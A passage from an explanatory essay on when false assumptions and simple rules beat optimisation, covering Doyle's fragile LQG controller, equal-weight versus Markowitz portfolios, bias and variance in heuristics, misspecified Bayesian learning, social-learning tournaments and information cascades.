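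The curse also depends on whether the options share the same errors. Smith and Winkler mention a company that compares several ways of developing an oil field, all based on the same estimate of how much oil is there. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks too good by a similar amount, and the company may still choose the best one. The estimate doesn't change the value of not drilling, however, so a false premise shared by all the plans distorts the choice between acting and doing nothing. The rumour about Comet Ping Pong raised the apparent value of every plan to rescue children, including the friend's suggestion of a camera, but not the value of staying at home.

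### A controller with no margin for error

The charity went wrong by comparing many options whose values it had estimated badly. In a purer case from control engineering, an optimal rule fails because a single number in its model is off by 1 per cent.

An optimal controller is a rule for steering a system, such as an aircraft, with the lowest average penalty. When sensors measure the system's full state, meaning every quantity that determines what it will do next, the standard optimal controller is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR. *Robustness* is the degree to which a conclusion or decision stays good when its assumptions are somewhat wrong, and the LQR is very robust. According to *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), which designs controllers for an aircraft prone to rocking from side to side, the system is guaranteed to stay stable if the control action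 is anywhere from half as strong as intended to any number of times stronger, or if it lags by up to 60 degrees of a cycle.

Most systems have fewer sensors than that, so the controller must estimate part of the state. The optimal design then adds a Kalman filter, which combines the sensor readings with the model's predictions, and applies the LQR rule to the filter's estimates. Engineers call the combination LQG, for linear quadratic Gaussian. In 1978 John Doyle showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins.

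Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, x₁ and x₂:

rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

sensor reading = x₁ + v

Here u is the control, w is a random disturbance of strength σ, and v is sensor noise of strength 1. Without control, both variables grow exponentially. The cost to minimise is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q means that the designer cares more about keeping the state near zero than about saving effort. The optimal control is −f times the sum of the two estimated variables, and the filter corrects both estimates by d times the gap between the sensor reading and the reading it predicted, where

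f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Now suppose that the real system multiplies the control by m, while the designer's model assumes that m is exactly 1. Doyle worked out the equation that governs the two variables and their two estimates together, and showed that the system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

With q and σ both at 60, the square roots are both 8, so d and f are both 10 and df is 100. The first condition then requires m to be below 1.01, so a control 1 per cent stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. The second condition requires m to be above 0.92, and the remaining conditions for stability, which Doyle did not need for his proof, raise that limit to about 0.93.

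Larger values of q and σ reduce the controller's tolerance for excess strength. When both are 10,000, the tolerance is about one part in ten thousand. Smaller values help very little, because d and f are always more than 4, so the tolerance in this system never reaches 1/16, or 6.25 per cent.

The same system is easy to control when sensors measure both variables. The stability condition becomes mf > 2, so with f at 10 the control can have any strength above a fifth of what was intended, with no upper limit. Both controllers are optimal for the information they have, so optimality alone does not cause the fragility. The LQG controller uses the model to estimate the system's state and also to choose a response. If the control is stronger than the model assumes, the filter estimates the state wrongly, and the controller acts on that estimate. Chesterton's madman similarly uses his conspiracy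 theory to interpret the denials as well as to decide whom to fear.

A simple rule does much better on Doyle's system. Engineers often use a three-term controller, which reacts to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change, and they can tune it by a rule of thumb instead of solving an optimisation problem. One standard tuning keeps Doyle's system stable at any control strength above about a third of the intended one. If the model were exactly right, the LQG controller would do better by the cost measure above, which it minimises.

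Doyle proved that LQG controllers are not guaranteed to be robust, and he concluded that designers must test the margins of each one. His proof does not show that they are usually fragile. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, call a close relative of his example "contrived", but they add that similar sensitivity appears in real systems that respond strongly to control in some directions and weakly in others. They studied how much data is needed to learn a good controller for such a system. If σ now stands for both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort, the loss from imperfect learning grows at least as fast as 1/σ^1.5 as σ shrinks, so dividing σ by 100 multiplies the data needed by at least 1,000. Better sensors and a smaller penalty make learning harder because they make the optimal controller more aggressive.

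Lee and colleagues also point out that the LQR guarantee holds for systems that run in continuous time. When a controller acts at separate moments, as a computer does, the margin can shrink towards zero even if the sensors measure everything.

Physicists ran into this problem at LIGO, the American observatory that detects gravitational waves. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both measures of performance had poor stability margins, while the hand-tuned controller was stable enough to run. The researchers then added a limit on sensitivity to the optimisation and obtained controllers that were both quiet and robust. Doyle's result had already led to much work in the 1980s on restoring the lost margins, according to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025).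 One method, which Doyle himself suggested, produces a better controller by deliberately using a false assumption: the designer builds the filter as if the system were noisier than it is.

### Dividing money equally

Investors can divide their money by optimisation or by a rule that needs no model. In about the fourth century Rabbi Issac bar Aha advised people to keep a third of their wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz derived the optimal division for an investor who cares only about average return and risk. To use his formula, investors have to estimate each asset's expected return and volatility, and the correlations between assets, from past prices.

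DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared the equal split, which they call 1/N, with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Several of the models included corrections for estimation error. Each month, the researchers estimated each model's inputs from past returns, usually those of the previous 120 months, formed the portfolio, and recorded its return in the following month. No model was consistently better than 1/N on the Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its volatility), the certainty equivalent (the riskless return that an investor would accept instead), or the amount of trading.

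An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives monthly Sharpe ratios that show how much estimation error reduced performance. On portfolios of American industrial sectors, an optimiser who knew the true averages and correlations for the period would have scored 0.38, about twice the 0.19 of the equal split. Markowitz's formula with estimates from past data scored only 0.08, so the loss from estimation error outweighed the gain from optimising.

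The draft also gives an example with two assets. Both have a true expected return of 8 per cent a year and a volatility of 20 per cent, and their correlation is 0.99, so the right division is half and half. If an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent and gets everything else right, the formula gives a weight of 635 per cent for the first asset and −535 per cent for the second, which means borrowing the second asset and selling it to buy more of the first. The investor expects a return of about 14.4 per cent, but the true expected return is still 8 per cent, and the volatility has risen from 20 to about 26 per cent. An error of one percentage point in a premise has produced an error of more than six points in the conclusion.

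Real data produced far more extreme weights, and on one set of industry portfolios the formula's recommendations ranged from about −3.8 million per cent to almost 970,000 per cent. An investor's common sense would catch this error, as it would have in Welch's case. The 1/N rule cannot produce such weights because it gives every asset an equal share, and this caps d in the danger formula.

Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's formula would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of history for 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50, before it could be expected to beat 1/N. They wanted 1/N used as a benchmark and did not recommend it as a way to invest. They found that optimising should win when the history is long, the number of assets is small, and the true optimum is much better than an equal split.

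In *In Defense of Optimization*, Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010) replied that the inputs were at fault. Short samples of past returns often give implausible expectations, such as a high return for whatever has just done well. With longer samples, or with simple assumptions that anyone could have made in advance, optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones. In a 2025 restatement of the paper, the three blame "naïve five-year return extrapolations" and argue that preferring 1/N means treating all information about returns and risks as worthless.

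That last step goes too far. For 1/N to win, the information only has to be poor enough that acting on it as if it were exact does more harm than ignoring it. The problem was also not confined to five-year samples, since the main results of DeMiguel and colleagues used ten years. Still, the two sides largely agree on the main point, since both blame the estimates of expected returns. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) describes errors in these estimates as about ten times as harmful as errors in estimates of volatility. Among the 14 models, the one with the best Sharpe ratios ignored expected returns and forbade negative holdings. Like equal-weight investors, Kritzman and colleagues discard most of what recent returns seem to show, but they still optimise afterwards.

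Later data have not settled the dispute. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Again no strategy beat 1/N throughout, but more of them beat it some of the time. On one set of 24 American portfolios, Markowitz's formula had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, against 0.19 for the equal split, but on a set of industry portfolios it had 0.06 against 0.22. Even on the first set, it had a lower certainty equivalent than the equal split.

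*The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization* notes that an equal split (1/N) can beat the estimated optimum and still be far from the true optimum.

### Bias and variance

The psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, give a general account of why a rule that ignores information can predict better than one that uses it. They start from a standard result in statistics:

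total error = bias² + variance + noise

If many people each draw a different sample of data and use the same method to make a prediction, the bias is the gap between their average prediction and the truth. The variance measures how widely their predictions scatter around that average, and the noise is randomness that no method could predict. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern. But it also fits accidents of its particular sample, so its variance is high.

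Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10. A rule of thumb always gives 9, so its bias is 1, its variance is 0 and its squared error is 1. Another method averages n measurements, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 5. It has no bias, but its variance is 25/n. With ten measurements, its squared error averages 2.5, so the rule of thumb is better. The two methods do equally well at 25 measurements, and with 100 the averaging method is better because its squared error averages only 0.25.

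Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of varying complexity to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London in 2000. More complex curves fitted the sampled days better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days. They then invented a place where the true pattern was a polynomial of degree 3 and added noise. A polynomial of degree 2 is a *misspecified model* of this place, meaning that none of the curves it allows matches the true pattern. A polynomial of degree 10 can match it exactly, but with 30 observations the degree-2 polynomial predicted better. A false assumption can therefore help someone who has little data, if it is roughly right and keeps them from believing in patterns that are not there.

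Two simple rules did well on real problems. In *tallying*, a person counts the cues favoring each option and ignores how strong they are. In *take-the-best*, a person checks the cues in order of how often each has been right and decides by the first that separates the two options. Researchers compared both rules with multiple regression, which calculates the best weight for every cue, in 20 studies on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Regression best fit the data used to calculate its weights, but both simple rules were more accurate on average on new cases. Take-the-best used only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists had predicted beforehand that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

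These results show how well the rules predict, but not whether ordinary people use them. Gigerenzer and Brighton think most people do, at least in some settings, but *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) reanalyses part of their evidence and disputes it. The filtering claim can be true only if the rules predict well and people use them.

The theory in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) extends the argument to how far a reasoner should trust its own assumptions. It holds that adding cues to a judgement first improves it and then makes it worse, and that the decline starts after fewer cues when the reasoner is less sure how much weight its prior beliefs deserve. The paper tests this on seven language models in 7,875 trials. As the theory predicted, prompting the models to think harder made their answers worse only on questions without a settled answer. This is weaker evidence than the 20 studies,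 because someone has to judge which answers to such questions are worse, while the studies could check predictions against actual outcomes such as a school's dropout rate.

### When the simple rule loses

Simple rules do worse than more complex methods when there is enough evidence to support the complexity. The rule of thumb that always gives 9 does worse after 25 measurements, and Markowitz's formula would outperform 1/N after a few centuries of stable markets, or much sooner with only three assets. Early research on tallying found that it did well when the cues together explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, when there were ten or fewer cases for each cue, and when the cues overlapped in what they measured. Outside those conditions, calculating the weights is more likely to be worthwhile.

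A simple rule can lose even when its assumptions are right. Gigerenzer and Brighton built an artificial environment in which the cues were unrelated to one another and each outweighed all the later ones combined. A more laborious version of take-the-best, which re-orders the cues according to what earlier ones have settled, had lower variance and so predicted better than the simple version, even though take-the-best has no bias there. In a second environment, where the cues were closely related, the simple version predicted better, so nobody could have chosen the better version by looking at the rules alone.

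A simple rule also has premises, though the person who follows it may never state them. Someone who tallies reasons has to know whether each one counts for or against an option. An investor who divides money equally assumes that everything on the list deserves a share, and will put a twenty-fifth of the money into a company that is obviously about to fail. The charity in the earlier example did well to fund its familiar programme because that programme was worth 10. If it had been worth 5, the novel schemes would have been better even at 8, and the charity's caution would have led to a worse result every time.

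The simplest rule is to do nothing, but on Doyle's system a disturbance to x₂ then doubles about every 0.7 units of time. Under the LQG controller with q and σ at 60, and a control that is 2 per cent too strong, the system is also unstable, but the disturbance takes about 16 units of time to double. An engineer who had to choose between the two should use the fragile LQG controller and take the extra time to find out what is wrong with the model.

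## Does experience correct someone who learns from a false assumption?

Someone who only updates beliefs within a model may never find its fault, whereas an engineer who suspects that the model is wrong can look for it. In Bayesian updating, a person gives each possibility a probability. After every observation, the person multiplies each probability by how likely that possibility made the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A possibility that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because zero times anything is zero.

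Suppose a gambler is sure that a coin lands heads either 30 or 60 per cent of the time, and thinks the two equally likely. In fact the coin is fair. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 1.14. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the gambler considers 60 per cent about 800 times as likely as 30 per cent. The gambler grows surer with further flips but never considers the true figure, 50 per cent.

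Robert Berk proved in 1966 that this happens generally. As observations pile up, belief concentrates on whichever of the permitted possibilities is closest to the truth, as Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, restates the theorem. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) / Q(y))

where P(y) is the true probability of outcome y, Q(y) is its probability under the possibility in question, and the sum runs over all outcomes. For the coin, D is about 0.02 for 60 per cent and 0.09 for 30 per cent. The closest possibility may still be a long way off, since updating compares the possibilities only with one another. Anyone who simply counted the heads would suspect that both of the gambler's figures were wrong, but that check is not part of Bayes' rule.

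Berk's theorem does not settle which belief a learner will reach when several fit the evidence equally well. Jin's example is a worker with a stalled career. Either she has no ability, in which case her circumstances made no difference, or she has some ability and her circumstances cancelled it exactly. Both explanations fit her record perfectly, but the second requires exact values for both her ability and her circumstances, while the first requires one only for her ability. More of the possibilities close to the first explanation also fit the record fairly well, so updating leads her to blame herself, even if the second explanation is true and she never ruled it out. But this can happen only when circumstances cancel ability exactly, which is very unlikely.

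The theorem also assumes that the learner only observes. Most people act on their beliefs, and their actions change what they see next. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews how economists have extended the theory to such cases. One result is that beliefs may never settle.

Suppose a firm considers two models of demand (the numbers are invented). In the steep model, sales are 16 − 2 × price, and revenue is highest at a price of 4. In the flat model, sales are 6 − 0.5 × price, and revenue is highest at a price of 6. True sales are 7 − 0.5 × price. If the firm charges 4, it sells 5 units. The flat model predicted 4 and the steep model 8, so the firm moves towards the flat model and a price of 6. At that price it sells 4 units, exactly as the steep model predicted, so the firm moves back and never tries the best price, which is 7.

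*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses firms that pick one of their models at random, in proportion to its current probability, and charge the best price under that model. A firm in this position should expect its prices to keep moving however much data it collects. A firm can tell whether it is in this position by checking whether its models recommend different prices and which model the sales at each price favour.

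### Self-defeating learning

A person whose beliefs do settle can be worse off than one who keeps changing course. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) study someone who is certain they have more ability than they do in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*. The person's results also depend on an outside circumstance, which they have to learn about to choose the best action. When results disappoint, they are too sure of their ability to blame it, so they blame the circumstance and change their action to suit what they now believe it to be. This makes their results worse, and they blame the circumstance even more.

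Management researchers call a similar pattern "set-up-to-fail syndrome". A manager who expected more from a subordinate responds with closer control and duller tasks, the subordinate loses motivation, and the manager takes the poorer work as confirmation. Heidhues and colleagues also suggest that a government disappointed by its drug policy might crack down, make the problem worse and then crack down harder. The paper uses these examples as illustrations and does not test them.

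In its simplest version the theory has the form

output = ability + circumstance − L(action − circumstance)

plus random noise. L is the loss from an action that does not suit the circumstance. It is zero when the two match and grows equally in both directions. Let the loss be 0.2 times the squared gap, and let the policymaker's true ability and the true circumstance both be 0. The best action is then 0, which is also the customary policy, and it yields an average output of 0. The policymaker is certain that their ability is 1. They keep each policy long enough for the noise to average out, and then ask what circumstance would explain the result.

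| Round | Action | Output expected | Output obtained | Circumstance inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.20 | −1.20 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −0.20 | −0.29 | −1.29 |
| 4 | −1.29 | −0.29 | −0.33 | −1.33 |
| Eventually | −1.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −1.38 |

The policymaker began with a correct view of the circumstance and ends up wrong about it by 1.38, with a lasting loss of 0.38. (The table assumes that they always take their last action to have been the right one. A stricter reasoner would also allow for the loss that they now think the last action caused. The errors would then run 0.85, 1.13, 1.25 and 1.31, and end at the same 1.38.)

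A second policymaker, just as conceited, always takes the customary action of 0. This policymaker also comes to believe the circumstance is worse than it is, but loses nothing, because the belief never affects the policy and the customary action is the best one. If the customary action were off by 2, this policymaker would lose 0.8 in every period, more than twice what the first loses by learning. In this example, following custom beats misguided learning only if the customary action is within 1.38 of the best one.

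Someone who underestimates their ability does much less damage. If the policymaker thinks their ability is −1, the first result is better than they expected, and they infer a circumstance of 1. But when they act on that belief, output is −0.2 instead of the 0 they expected, so they lower their estimate to 0.8. After some smaller corrections, the error settles at about 0.85, with a loss of about 0.15. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this version of the theory, an underconfident person never loses more than the size of their underestimate, while an overconfident person can lose any multiple of their overestimate.

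The overconfident person's error grows with the importance of getting the action right. If the loss is 0.1 times the squared gap, the error settles at 1.13 and the loss is 0.13. At 0.24 times, the error settles at 1.67 and the loss is 0.67. Above 0.25, no belief explains the results and the error grows without end. Heidhues and colleagues exclude this case by limiting how steeply the loss can rise. The error grows with the stakes because each mistaken adjustment does more harm, and the policymaker needs a bleaker view of the world to account for it.

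By the last row of the table, the policymaker expects an output of −0.38 and gets it. Even over an unlimited record, the noise they inferred for each period would fit exactly the pattern they expected. The record lacks the evidence that would expose the mistake because they no longer vary their actions. If they returned to the customary policy, they would expect an output of −0.76 and get 0. With an ability of 1, no single circumstance can explain the results of both policies, so they would have to question their belief about ability. But a policymaker who is sure that the old policy would double the losses has little reason to try it.

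People can also avoid correction by switching tasks. In another version of the theory, an overconfident person has an alternative task available. They may become so pessimistic about the circumstances of their current task that they drop it when a realistic person would have kept it. What they learned about those circumstances doesn't apply to the new task, so they can go on for years without learning much about themselves.

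Sometimes the false belief does no harm. If a team's output depends only on its total ability and on how hard one member works, a conceited member will underrate the others by as much as they overrate themselves. These errors cancel, like those Goetz described, so the member estimates the total correctly and puts in the right amount of effort. Heidhues and colleagues show that learning reliably leads to the best action only when ability and circumstance affect output through a combination like this total.

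### Tests in the laboratory

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested the theory on 171 men in Bonn, most of them students. The men took an intelligence test, and a week later the researchers measured where each thought he ranked. Of the 171, 79 rated themselves too high (by about 30 percentiles on average), 79 too low, and 13 correctly.

Each man then had four guesses per round to find a hidden whole number between −10 and 10. After each guess he saw a score that rose with his true rank on the test and with the hidden number, and fell with the distance between his guess and that number. Printed tables showed him which ranks and numbers were consistent with each score, so he didn't need to be good at arithmetic. The researchers told everyone to begin with 0. In three of the six rounds, each new score reflected the latest guess. In the other three,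 which served as a control, the later scores still depended on the first guess, so acting on a mistaken belief could not produce misleading new evidence.

When scores reflected the latest guess, the overconfident men's second, third and fourth guesses averaged 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5 below the truth, compared with about 3.1, 2.7 and 2.7 below it in the control rounds. Underconfident men whose scores reflected their latest guess first overshot by about 3.1 and later by about 1.7, as the theory predicts. So feedback on their own guesses increased the overconfident men's error, but most of that error was present after a single score, and the later drift added less than one point. The effect on the overconfident men was about 40 per cent smaller than predicted, mainly because some of them revised their opinion of themselves, which the theory assumes nobody does. By the end, 18 per cent of the overconfident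 men and 30 per cent of the underconfident ones had their own rank right.

A year later the researchers repeated the experiment with 155 people whose scores depended on somebody else's test result. Those who overrated the other person finished more than a point closer to the hidden number than those who had overrated themselves. The correction rates also reversed, with 27 per cent of those who had set the rank too high correcting their view, compared with 18 per cent of those who had set it too low. People seem to hold on to a false premise more firmly when it flatters them, so part of the problem would not affect a reasoner without vanity. Some drift remained, however, even when the rank was someone else's.

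A second experiment was closer to the case in which the truth has a probability of zero. Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, had 128 people take a short intelligence test and estimate the probability that they had finished in each fifth of the ranking. Forty-two gave zero probability to their true fifth and to every fifth below it. Everyone then chose how much to invest in a project of unknown quality, over 1,000 periods. The best investment equalled the project's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants had a report that did the Bayesian arithmetic and showed what the results so far implied about the project for each possible rank.

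Towards the end, the 42 overconfident participants were investing about 10 points less than they should have, while everyone else was close to the best amount on average. A perfect Bayesian who started with the same beliefs as the 42 would have invested about 17 points too little. According to the theory, participants whose results came from their own investments should have done worse than those whose results came from a fixed investment of 100, but they didn't. This is weak evidence against the self-defeating part of the theory, because the comparison involved only about twenty overconfident people on each side.

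The 42 did better than the theory predicts because they became less sure of themselves. By the end, 22 per cent of them, or about nine people, gave some probability to the rank they had ruled out. A consistent Bayesian cannot do this, so they escaped a false premise by breaking the rule they were supposed to follow. This fits Salamon's suspicion that inconsistency protects people from their own theories. But inconsistency also led people into error, since 13 per cent of those who had allowed for the truth at the start had ruled it out by the end.

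### When people replace a bad model

People who abandon a premise usually have another one to turn to. In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) imagines someone who uses one model to make decisions but keeps track of a rival. The person updates by Bayes' rule within the current model, and also compares how probable all the observations so far are under each model. They switch when the observations are more probable under the rival by more than a set ratio. The gambler with the two wrong figures for the coin would soon switch to a rival model in which the chance of heads is 50 per cent. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the results are already about 7.7 times as probable under that model as under the 60 per cent figure, and the ratio keeps growing.

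The overconfident policymaker might never switch to another model. Once they expect −0.38 and get −0.38, even a rival model with the true values for ability and circumstance cannot predict the results better. Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every possible rival, including the true model, if and only if it has a resting point like this one, where its predictions exactly match the results of the person's own actions, and the person has some chance of reaching that point and never leaving it.

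The person must also start out nearly convinced of the belief at that resting point. If their beliefs are more spread out, at least one rival model would always make them give up their own. An overconfident policymaker may therefore give up a false model if a good rival appears early, but keep it if the rival appears after years of apparent confirmation.

Some errors survive this competition better than others. An investor who is far too pessimistic about the stock market stays out of it and never sees the returns that would prove them wrong, while one who is far too optimistic buys shares and discovers the mistake. Overconfidence also tends to outlast underconfidence, because an overconfident person's mistaken inferences reinforce one another, while an underconfident person's work against one another. Even someone who starts with the true model may drop it if they consider enough rival models,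 because one of them will fit the past better by luck. Ba finds that limiting the number of rivals and demanding a larger advantage before switching prevents this.

A person can also worry that none of their models is right without having an alternative in mind. In Lanzani (2025), *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, a decision-maker with this worry hedges against it, but the worry fades when a model explains past results well. Behaviour can then cycle as the worry comes and goes. This caution would help the firm that keeps changing its prices, because neither of its models keeps predicting well. It would help the overconfident policymaker only early on, because their worry would fade as the false belief settled.

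A change in conditions can expose the error again. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, apply the same reasoning to people who are wrong about their own motives. A smoker who cares less about the future than they think has to explain why they keep smoking, and may decide that it helps them concentrate. That belief makes them smoke more. In time they predict their own smoking accurately, but they still wrongly expect to quit once a stressful period at work is over. When it ends and they keep smoking, they have evidence against their view of themselves, although the theory assumes that they will find something else to blame. The economists see a similar pattern in data on experienced payday-loan borrowers, who misjudged how they would respond to a new incentive.

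Conditions also change when someone else takes charge. Heidhues and colleagues (2018) suggest that two political parties with opposite theories of what has gone wrong might each learn in a self-defeating way while in office. Each would at first improve matters by undoing some of what the other had done, so frequent changes of government would keep both errors small, even if neither party became any wiser.

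When people compete, a wrong model can persist even against one that fits the evidence better. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) find this in *Which misspecifications persist?*, where they assume that models spread when they lead to actions with higher payoffs. In the pricing example, when firms use the flat model and charge 6, the steep model fits their sales figures exactly and the flat one does not. But a firm that switched to the steep model would cut its price to 4 and earn 20 instead of 24, so firms that copied the highest earner would keep the flat model.

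## When does copying other people limit error, and when does it spread it?

The firms that copied the highest earner did well even though their model of demand was wrong. Copying can spread a useful practice among people who don't know why it works, because they copy what others have kept doing after seeing the results. Habits that ruin people tend to die out, which filters the habits left to copy. This is the main argument for the filtering claim, that conformity removes error or stops people from acting on it.

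### Copying what works

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, 2010) reports a computer tournament that tested how much people should rely on learning from others (social learning) rather than by trial and error. The organisers offered €10,000 for the best strategy and received 104 entries, mostly from academics.

Each strategy controlled simulated agents in a world with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had high ones, and the payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent chose one of three moves. If it chose "Innovate", it learned a random new behaviour and its exact payoff. If it chose "Observe", it learned what another agent was doing, sometimes with errors about the behaviour or the payoff. If it chose "Exploit", it performed a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to receive a payoff. Agents died at random, and those with higher average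 payoffs were more likely to leave offspring, which usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last quarter of the simulation.

The winner was *discountmachine*, by Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap of Queen's University in Canada. It learned almost entirely by observing, and it trusted information less as the information aged:

expected payoff = w × (1 − c)^i + m × (1 − (1 − c)^i)

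Here w is the payoff the agent remembers, i is the number of rounds since it learned w, c is its estimate of the chance that a payoff changes in any round, and m is the average payoff of all behaviours. Suppose the agent learned ten rounds ago that a behaviour had a payoff of 20, the average is 5, and c is 5 per cent. The agent should expect the behaviour's current payoff to be about 14.

The organisers had not expected copying to do so well. Observing took as much time as innovating, and in the first stage 53 per cent of attempts to observe taught the agent nothing new. But agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew, so agents that copied them benefited from that selection. With the kind of payoffs the tournament used, if a random behaviour has an average payoff of 10, the best of two averages 15 and the best of five about 23. When the organisers changed the simulation so that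 agents no longer selected their best behaviour, copying did badly. When they rewrote *discountmachine* so that it could only innovate, it came last among the ten finalists.

The filter worked because agents learned how beneficial a behaviour was as soon as they performed it. Someone who repeats a rumour about a pizza restaurant seldom finds out whether it is true, and usually loses nothing if it is false. Hearing the rumour from such a person is therefore no assurance that anyone has checked it and found it true.

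### If everyone copies

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers pointed out that people who only copy add no new information, so if everyone copies, nobody notices when the world changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right practice gives a benefit of 10 and a wrong one gives none. Learners always find the right practice, but the effort of finding it reduces their benefit by 2, to 8. Copiers avoid that effort by imitating a random member of the previous generation. In one generation out of ten, the world changes and the old practice becomes wrong.

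| Share of people who copy | Chance that a copier is right | Copier's average earnings | Learner's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 90% | 9.0 | 8 |
| 50% | 82% | 8.2 | 8 |
| 56% | 80% | 8.0 | 8 |
| 80% | 64% | 6.4 | 8 |
| Everyone | 0% | 0 | – |

Copiers earn more than other people at first, so copying spreads until about 56 per cent of people copy. At that point everyone earns 8, the same as before anyone copied. This result is known as Rogers's paradox.

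People can avoid the paradox if they check what they copy. Suppose everyone copies first, can tell at no cost whether the practice still works, and spends 2 on learning only when it doesn't. Everyone is then right in every generation, and average earnings rise to 9.8. The whole gain depends on people being able to tell when a practice has stopped working.

In the tournament, finalists that copied more earned slightly more on average, but weak strategies that copied more earned much less. So skilful copying can help a population. However, the strategies that won in competition tended to earn the least when they were the only strategy in a population, because they had relied on other strategies' discoveries, an effect Rendell describes as parasitic. Strategies that only copied could keep their earnings high on their own only because copying mistakes sometimes introduced a new behaviour.

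People in real contests also copy heavily. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* analyses contests in which entrants could see and reuse one another's code. At least half the lines were new in only 3.8 per cent of entries, and entrants copied mainly from the current leader. But *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* reports that those who always copied did relatively poorly, as did those who always innovated. The best performers copied the leader and added ideas of their own.

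In a later tournament with 51 entries, agents could also spend time improving a behaviour they knew. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, found that this seldom benefited the improver, since others could copy the result without doing the work. The simplest copying strategy, which observed once and then did the same thing for life, could displace cleverer strategies once a population had highly refined behaviours, but lost to them when behaviours were unrefined. Blind copying therefore works better for someone who inherits a practice that many people have improved, such as a traditional way of removing the poison from cassava, than for someone with a new problem.

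As agents in this tournament settled on a few refined behaviours, the others disappeared from use and then from memory. Successful copying therefore gradually removes the variety that Burke's argument for custom depends on.

### Majorities and cascades

When people copy a belief before anyone has seen the results of acting on it, the case for copying depends on how many people reached the belief independently. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they instead got their answers from three websites, each right 60 per cent of the time and used by about a third of them, the majority is right only about 65 per cent of the time. Independence makes the majority less reliable, however, when most of the evidence is misleading. If each person is independently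 right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time.

An *information cascade* happens when people in a sequence each copy the choices before them and disregard their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when people all reason correctly and don't care about fitting in.

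Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to plant a new seed, which is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each farmer has run a private trial that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, and can see earlier farmers' choices but not their trial results.

The first farmer follows her trial. The second can work out the result of her trial from her choice. If his own trial agrees, he does what she did, and if it disagrees, the two results cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose the new seed really is better. The first two farmers then

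- both plant it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + ½ × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48
- both refuse it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.28
- choose differently with probability 0.24.

If they both plant, the third farmer can infer that the seed is better with a probability of 63 per cent. Should her own trial have failed, this falls to 53 per cent, which still favours planting. She therefore plants whatever her trial showed, and her choice tells the fourth farmer nothing. The fourth farmer is in the same position as the third, and so is everyone after them. If the first two farmers choose differently, their evidence cancels and the third starts afresh. The chance that the farmers eventually settle on the right choice is therefore

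0.48 / (0.48 + 0.28) = 0.63

So a long line of farmers is right about 63 per cent of the time, barely more often than a single farmer with a single trial. If they could see one another's trials, they would almost certainly settle on the right choice in the end. More reliable evidence helps, but cascades still waste most of it:

| Accuracy of each person's evidence | Majority of 101 independent people is right | Cascade is right |
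|---|---|---|
| 55% | 84% | 57% |
| 60% | 98% | 63% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 86% |

Because a cascade uses so little evidence, it also limits the harm from bad evidence. If the trials were right only 40 per cent of the time but the farmers believed the figure was 60 per cent, the cascade would be right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the majority of 101 people deciding independently.

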